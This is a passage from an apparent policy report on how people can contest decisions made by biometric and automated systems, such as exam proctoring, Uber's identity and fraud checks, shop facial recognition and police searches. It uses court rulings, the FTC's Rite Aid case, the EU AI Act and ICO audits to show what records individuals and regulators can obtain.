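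Login data are weak evidence either way, because a student who learns to sit with a bright lamp in her face will log fewer failures, which hides the software's weakness. Glasses and skin colour may also act together, with glasses causing more failures on darker faces. Separating their effects would require comparing failure rates for students with and without glasses in each skin colour group, but universities don't normally record skin colour. A test with volunteers under the same lighting would have been more direct, but only the university or the supplier could have run it on the version used in her exams.

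Pocornie did win on the university's handling of her complaint, which she could contest without knowing how the software worked. Ad Valvas' *‘VU didn’t discriminate with software, but they did with handling the complaint’* reports that the university took seven months to deal with the complaint, and that the institute attributed the delay to racial discrimination. The university apologised. Exam monitoring is now on the AI Act's high-risk list, so if a university accuses a student based on such software, the student can also ask for an explanation under Article 86.

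### Pa Edrissa Manjang's selfies

Pa Edrissa Manjang had the kind of evidence that a person judged on behaviour lacks. He had delivered for Uber Eats in Oxfordshire since November 2019, and the app required selfies to confirm his identity. Bates Wells, the law firm that represented him, says the company removed him from the platform in 2021 and told him it had found "continued mismatches" in his photos. Because this was a failed verification, anyone could compare the selfies with his profile photograph and see whether they showed the same man.

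The Uber Eats driver still had to sue. Moss (2024), in *Uber Eats settles driver’s facial recognition discrimination claim*, reports that he brought claims for indirect race discrimination, harassment and victimisation in October 2021, and that a judge refused to strike them out after a hearing in May 2022 and largely confirmed that decision in September 2023. The UK's equality regulator, which funded the case with a drivers' union, noted that it was still at a preliminary stage. The union argued that the number of selfies the app required amounted to racial harassment. Uber maintains that its check includes "robust human review", according to Biometric Update's *Uber Eats settles driver’s biometric ID verification discrimination case*.

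The tribunal had scheduled a final hearing for November 2024, but the parties settled in March. Manjang received an undisclosed sum, and BBC News' *Payout for Uber Eats driver over face scan bias case* reports that he got his account back. BCLP's *UK HR Two Minute Monthly* (2024) notes that no tribunal will now test whether the software was biased. Manjang could have returned to work in 2021 without that answer if someone with the authority to restore his account had looked at the photographs, which would have taken a few minutes.

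### What Uber had to tell its drivers

The Amsterdam appeal court's rulings of 4 April 2023 concern judgements of conduct. Uber's software used trip records, not data about drivers' bodies, to detect fraud, but software used by banks and universities produces similar accusations. In one of the three cases, Uber had sent four drivers messages saying it had deactivated their accounts for fraudulent activities. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, three of the messages gave no details and one described the behaviour. Uber called the decisions final.

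Uber argued that humans had decided to deactivate the drivers. Its software applied dozens of fraud rules, and two members of a risk team then considered the facts. The court found that Uber had not explained how these people influenced the result, and saw no evidence that anyone had heard the side of the three drivers who got no details. It treated those decisions as fully automated, which entitled the drivers to an explanation under the GDPR. The driver who had received details lost, because Uber had interviewed this driver before the deactivation and the court accepted that a human had been involved.

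*Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023), a commentary on the rulings, sets out what Uber and its rival Ola had to disclose. Drivers were entitled to the factors behind a decision and their weight "at an aggregate level", in enough detail to understand the reasons. Trade secrets did not justify withholding everything. Metikoš criticises the court for limiting this right to fully automated decisions, because software can be crucial to a decision that a human ultimately makes. A real conversation protects a driver better than a list of factors, but for the driver who was interviewed, it also ended the right to that list.

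Even knowing which factors a system used may not be enough to contest an accusation. Sterling, in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, lists needless detours and accepting trips without intending to complete them among the reasons Uber's systems suspended drivers. A driver who learns that detours counted heavily can't respond until Uber identifies the trips. With a date and a route, he could show, for example, that the road was closed. An accusation about intention is harder to contest, since a trip record shows only that he accepted the trip and didn't complete it. He could explain that the passenger never appeared, and Uber could check that against the passenger's messages and both phones' locations.

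Uber then supplied only more information about the human review. The appeal court had already dismissed that review as symbolic, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023). In October 2023 a lower court found that Uber had not complied in the case of two drivers, one from the UK and one from Portugal. *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, by the drivers' union ADCU, puts the penalty at €4,000 a day with no upper limit, so the €584,000 covers 146 days of non-compliance. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber nearly €825 million over automated deactivations, according to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026). Uber says that it will appeal, that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, and that humans review permanent ones.

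| Person | Asked for | Explanation received | Won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robin Pocornie | A finding that the software discriminated | Login data and a study she couldn't read | A finding about the handling of her complaint, and an apology |
| Pa Edrissa Manjang | A finding of race discrimination and harassment | "Continued mismatches" | Money and his account, but no ruling on the software |
| Three Uber drivers | Reasons, and a ruling against automated dismissal | "Fraudulent activities" | Both, though two of them had to return to court for the reasons |
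| The interviewed Uber driver | The same | A description of the behaviour | Nothing |

### Banks, voices and ways of walking

A customer whose bank freezes her account because of a fraud score is in a weaker position than the Uber drivers. The AI Act lists credit scoring as high-risk but exempts systems that detect financial fraud, so she has to rely on the GDPR. Laws against money laundering also forbid a bank to tell a customer that it has reported her to the authorities. The bank's silence can therefore be lawful in some cases, though not every freeze involves a report.

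Banks can also make Uber's argument that an explanation would teach fraudsters to avoid detection. The argument is stronger against disclosing the rules than against disclosing a person's own data. If a bank published how long a pause triggers an alert, fraudsters could coach their victims to type faster. The bank reveals much less if it tells one customer that it stopped her €4,000 payment on 3 March because she paused for a long time before confirming it. She can then reply that she was checking the invoice.

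A customer may need to contest a voice match rather than a rejection. In 2023 journalists in Britain and Australia got through telephone voice checks at a bank and a government agency with computer-generated copies of their own voices. If a thief does this with a customer's voice, the bank's record will show that her voice passed. Under EU payment law, a record that somebody used her login details is not necessarily enough to prove that she authorised the payment. She should ask for the number the call came from and for the recording, so that she and people who know her can listen to it.

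Gait evidence in court has mostly come from human experts, not software. In *R v Otway* (2011), the English Court of Appeal upheld a murder conviction after a podiatrist had compared the defendant's walk in police custody with that of a man on surveillance footage. Jurors could watch both recordings, but neither they nor the expert could know how many other people walk like that. According to a 2017 primer for judges from the Royal Society and the Royal Society of Edinburgh, the scientific support for the method was extremely limited, and there were no good data on how common particular features are. A similarity score from software might not fill that gap, so a defendant would be right to ask for the false match rate among people filmed from the same angle in similar clothes.

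### Emotion recognition

Since February 2025, the AI Act has banned systems that infer people's emotions from biometric data at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The Act bans these inferences rather than leaving people to challenge them individually because they are too unreliable. According to its recitals, people express emotions differently across cultures and situations, and even one person doesn't always express them in the same way. Pain and tiredness don't count as emotions, and neither does an obvious smile or frown, unless the system uses it to infer what the person feels.

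The EU ban on inferring emotions at work and in education changes what a student or an employee has to prove. A call centre worker whom software marks as angry only has to show that the software was inferring emotions, not that she was calm, which would be harder to prove. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines apply the ban to emotions inferred from how somebody types, but not from what they write, because the meaning of a text isn't biometric data. The guidelines also allow a university to use software that tracks where students look during an online exam and reports, for example, that a student looked away 14 times, as long as it doesn't infer emotions such as nervousness.

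A provider could try to avoid the ban by changing the label from "nervous" to "likely to cheat", because the Act defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions or intentions, while the ban mentions only emotions. A student could reply that if the software detects nervousness to predict cheating, it still infers an emotion. To prove that, she would need the provider's description of what the system measures.

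Outside workplaces and schools, emotion recognition is generally legal but counts as high-risk. A shop may use it to look for thieves, but since August 2026 it has had to tell people exposed to the system that it is running. A sign at the door would be enough, but it wouldn't tell a customer stopped by a guard that the software had rated him as agitated. He can ask for that rating as his own personal data. He knows better than the shop whether he was agitated, but he can't prove it, and the guard should have stopped him only for something he did.

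## What can regulators obtain that an individual cannot?

Three members of staff at a Sainsbury's in south London took Warren Rajah's shopping from him and told him to leave. SmarterArticles' *Facial Recognition in Shops* (2026) recounts that the shop's facial recognition system had raised an alert about somebody else, and staff approached the wrong man. To establish that he wasn't on the watchlist, the set of faces the cameras look for, Rajah had to send his passport and a headshot to Facewatch, which supplies the system.

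In April 2025 a B&M shop in Cardiff barred Byron Long for allegedly stealing £75 worth of goods on an earlier visit, when he had paid for a £7 packet of cat treats. Unlike in the other case, the software may well have recognised him correctly, since the error was in the accusation. Facewatch blamed human error in both cases. Each man could ask for the data about himself, but neither could find out how often staff make such mistakes, in which branches, or whether the people they stop come mostly from one ethnic group. Answering those questions requires the records of everyone the system flagged.

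### What Rite Aid's records showed

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, can compel companies to hand over such records. In December 2023 it sued the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, which settled without admitting or denying the allegations. According to the FTC's complaint (2023), Rite Aid used cameras to compare customers with a watchlist of at least tens of thousands of people it suspected of crime or dishonesty. Staff received alerts on their phones, usually with an instruction to approach the person, ask them to leave, and call the police if they refused. Rite Aid didn't tell customers about the system and ordered staff not to reveal it.

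Much of the evidence of false matches came from the times and places of the alerts and didn't require comparing faces. Staff in the Bronx created one watchlist entry that produced over 1,000 alerts in about two months, more than 99% of them in or near Los Angeles. Another entry produced over 900 alerts in more than 130 shops in five days. Over 2,000 alerts came so soon after an alert for the same entry in a distant shop that one person could not plausibly have caused both. A customer stopped in Los Angeles would have known only that staff had mistaken them for somebody else.

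These records still don't give an error rate. Staff were supposed to record the outcome of every alert, but between December 2019 and July 2020 they left about two thirds blank. Suppose a chain has 900 alerts, and staff recorded outcomes for 300 and marked 90 of those as bad matches. The share of false alerts could be anywhere from 10% (90 ÷ 900), if every unrecorded alert was right, to 77% (690 ÷ 900), if every one was wrong.

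The evidence on race and sex is indirect too. Rite Aid had never tested its software on different groups, so the FTC compared neighbourhoods and names. Alerts tended to have lower scores in shops where Black or Asian people were the largest group in the area, and for entries with typically feminine names. Low-scoring alerts were more often false. The list of shops also showed that about 80% of all Rite Aid shops were in areas where white people were the largest group, but about 60% of the shops with facial recognition were in other areas. Better software might have narrowed the gap in scores, but it wouldn't have changed which shops Rite Aid chose to monitor.

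Other documents showed what the company knew. An internal presentation that supported expanding the programme listed only one risk, "media attention and customer acceptance". The first supplier's contract disclaimed responsibility for false identifications. Customers had written to complain, including the mother of an 11-year-old girl whom staff had stopped and searched after a false match.

### What the order required Rite Aid to tell people

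The FTC's *Decision and Order*, which settled the case, bans Rite Aid from using facial recognition in its shops for five years. If Rite Aid uses another biometric system for security, such as voice or gait recognition, it must send written notices.

- A person whom Rite Aid adds to a watchlist must learn the reason, including any incident behind it, how long the company will keep the data, and how to get a copy of the sample.
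- A person against whom staff take harmful action because of an alert must learn the date, approximate time and place of the alert, what staff did, and how that relates to the alert.
- Anyone who complains must get a confirmation within seven days and, within 30 days after that, a written answer on whether the alert was wrong and how the company decided.

Rite Aid can withhold the notices for safety reasons or because of the nature of the incident. It must also review the watchlist monthly and remove any sample linked to two or more wrong alerts. Under this rule, the Bronx entry would soon have been removed if staff had recorded outcomes.

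These notices contain most of what Rajah and Long needed, and none of it describes how the software compares faces. But the order requires them only for future systems, and Rite Aid closed its last shops in 2025, so probably no customer received one. The order also made the company delete the photographs it had collected, unless the law required it to keep them. That protected customers' privacy but could also have destroyed the picture a wrongly banned customer needed as proof.

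### Which records to ask for

The Rite Aid case suggests what an investigator should request from any deployer:

| Record | What it can prove | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Search or alert log, with time, place and matched entry | One entry is matching many different people | Whether a particular match was right |
| Outcomes of alerts | How often staff rejected a match, and what they did to people | Mistakes that nobody noticed or wrote down |
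| Threshold settings, with dates | The deployer accepted more false matches to get more hits | How many people this harmed |
| Test reports by group | The software confuses strangers from some groups more often | Whether it does so with this deployer's cameras |
| Rules for adding people to the watchlist and removing them | Staff needed little evidence, or never had to delete anyone | Whether staff followed the rules |

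As with the wrongful arrests, a higher number of false alerts for Black customers could have several causes. A regulator needs test reports, the watchlist and visitor numbers together to tell these causes apart.

### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act will require organisations to create some of these records, though most of the duties begin in December 2027, like the other high-risk rules.

Under Article 11 and Annex IV of the EU AI Act, providers must document how they tested the system and how accurate it is for the specific groups it is meant to be used on. Regulators can therefore obtain the test reports, but usually not the threshold that a particular shop chose.

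High-risk systems must also keep logs automatically (Article 12). For remote identification, the logs must record at least the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. They need not include the similarity score, the other candidates or what staff did next. Deployers must keep the logs for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period. Robert Dillon was arrested more than eight months after the search that picked him out, so under that minimum the log could have been deleted by then. When police search recordings, Article 26(10) also requires the force to document each use in the case file.

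Before using most high-risk systems, public bodies and private companies that provide public services must assess the effects on fundamental rights (Article 27). The assessment covers who is likely to be harmed and how people can complain. These organisations must send the results to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the Act. An ordinary supermarket is exempt, so a regulator would have to look for the reasons for its watchlist rules in the impact assessment that data protection law requires.

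Providers must register high-risk systems in an EU database, and so must public authorities that use them (Article 49). Most entries are public, but those for police, migration and border control systems go into a section that only the Commission and certain authorities can read. Other public authorities publish a summary of their rights assessment, but police don't have to enter one even in the restricted section. Police also send regulators annual reports on their searches of recordings, but these leave out sensitive operational details.

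Anyone, including a campaign group, can complain to the market surveillance authority about a breach of the Act (Article 85), whereas only the affected person can use Article 86. But the authority only has to take the complaint into account. Under the GDPR, a data protection authority must tell the person the outcome, which they can challenge in court, so someone misidentified by a shop has reason to complain to both authorities.

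Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can also obtain the documentation that the Act requires if they need it for their work (Article 77). If the documentation isn't enough to show whether somebody's rights were breached, they can ask the market surveillance authority to organise a technical test. With this power, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights could have asked for a test of the exam software in Robin Pocornie's case.

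### What audits of police reveal

The UK isn't bound by the AI Act, but its data protection regulator, the ICO, has audited police use of facial recognition. Winson reports in *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight* that the ICO made 107 recommendations to five forces, which accepted all of them at least in part. Muncaster (2026) reports in *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Roll* that the forces complied better in live use, where cameras scan passers-by, than in retrospective use, where police search with recorded pictures. The ICO wanted clearer records of where personal information comes from and who receives it, and checks for accuracy, bias and whether the pictures come from appropriate sources.

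The public sees much less than the auditors do. Computer Weekly found that the published summary for the South Wales and Gwent forces gave the priority of each recommendation and whether it concerned live or retrospective use, but not what the force had to change. A person arrested after a search therefore can't tell whether the auditors had criticised the step that went wrong. The same article includes a police statement that the technology has never led to a wrongful arrest in South Wales and has raised no false alerts for several years. Outsiders can't check this without the alert outcomes.

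An audit can still give a defence lawyer something to ask about. ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) mentions that Essex Police paused its live deployments before the audit, after identifying possible accuracy and bias risks. Anyone Essex officers had stopped because of an earlier alert could ask for the force's findings.

The British Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) announces plans for a watchdog that could seek a court injunction to stop a police force from using the technology, and for a separate legal code for businesses, including shops. The plans still need legislation.

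### Shop watchlists

Meanwhile, British shops are sharing more with the police. *Facewatch will alert UK police in seconds when you're flagged* (Stan, 2026) reported in July that Facewatch would soon alert officers about four seconds after a flagged shopper enters. The campaign group Big Brother Watch, in *Surveillance firm Facewatch can send your photo directly to police* (2026), objects that the company can do this without the shopper's knowledge. A mistake like the one about Byron Long could then bring a police officer to the shop before the shopper had a chance to show a receipt.

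The ICO has already acted on sharing in the other direction, from police to a platform used by retailers. Officers of London's Metropolitan Police used Auror, where retailers share shoplifting reports and camera footage, without the force's approval between March 2023 and September 2024. *Free to use, never approved* (Heaton, 2026) summarises the ICO's findings that staff created about 500 accounts and, in 2024, uploaded personal information about 179 people, three of them under 18. Any of the 179 could have asked the police for their own data, but would probably not have thought to ask about an unapproved platform. The ICO issued a reprimand and an enforcement notice in October 2026. Tesco is now adopting Auror, along with retrospective facial recognition in 3,000 shops, according to Big Brother Watch's *Tesco to use non-live facial recognition in over 3,000 shops* (2026).

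New Zealand's Privacy Commissioner issued a legally binding code for biometrics that took effect in November 2025, and organisations already using biometrics had until August 2026 to comply. Organisations must be able to show that their system is effective and proportionate. They must also put safeguards in place and tell people clearly that they collect biometric data and why. Earlier, the Commissioner examined a supermarket trial in which the system raised 1,742 alerts and staff confirmed 1,208 as matches. Because staff recorded the outcomes, we can calculate that they rejected about 31% of the alerts, which nobody could do for Rite Aid. The 31% doesn't include false matches that staff wrongly confirmed.

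### When the officer decides within minutes

US immigration officers identify people in the street with a phone app called Mobile Fortify. The officer photographs a face, and the app searches government databases and returns a name and immigration details. According to a 2025 Department of Homeland Security document, people can't refuse the scan, and the government keeps the picture for 15 years. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House homeland security committee, said officials had told the committee that officers may treat a match as definitive and disregard a birth certificate.

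Illinois and Chicago sued the department in January 2026 over the app and other tactics, alleging that officers had used it more than 100,000 times. In an Oregon case, an official testified that the app had returned two different names for the same woman. At least one must have been wrong, but an officer who scans a face only once won't see the contradiction. Only the department, or somebody with power over it, can search the logs for people who got different names on different days and find out how common this is. Techdirt's *ICE Wants To Hand Out Its Unproven Facial Recognition Tech* (2026) covers a plan to give the technology to thousands of local police officers, which could scatter those records over many agencies.

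A person stopped in the street can't wait for an audit or an explanation of the match. They need a rule that requires the officer to check documents and call someone who can correct the record before detaining them. The same rule would help in Britain, where police are trying out similar searches in which officers photograph a person they have stopped and compare the face with a watchlist.

### Slow, short of staff and rarely on time

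Regulators usually act late. Rite Aid stopped using facial recognition in 2020, more than three years before the FTC's case. The ICO acted over Auror two years after the Metropolitan Police stopped using it. It fined Clearview AI in 2022, and the company was still fighting the fine in October 2026 (Burt, 2026, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*).

Money and staff are part of the reason. The Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner asks in *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026) whether Britain's planned watchdog will have enough resources and how anyone will enforce the code for shops. The US Department of Homeland Security cut most of its civil rights office's staff in March 2025.

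Even a regulator's successful case rarely reverses a decision about one person. The Dutch fine against Uber didn't restore any driver's account, and the drivers who won had gone to court themselves. Somebody with an alibi or a receipt is therefore better off using it at once than waiting for a regulator. A regulator is more useful against a recurring error. Deleting the Bronx entry would have prevented hundreds of false alerts in Los Angeles, whereas one customer's successful complaint might have ended with an apology and a voucher. Regulators' findings can also help later complainants, as general research on face detection helped Pocornie.

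A regulator could also order a deployer to find everyone it had acted against because of a faulty entry and tell them about the mistake. Police could often do this, because they record whom they arrest. A shop usually doesn't know the names of customers it has sent away, so it can't write to them afterwards and has to give them the notice before they leave.
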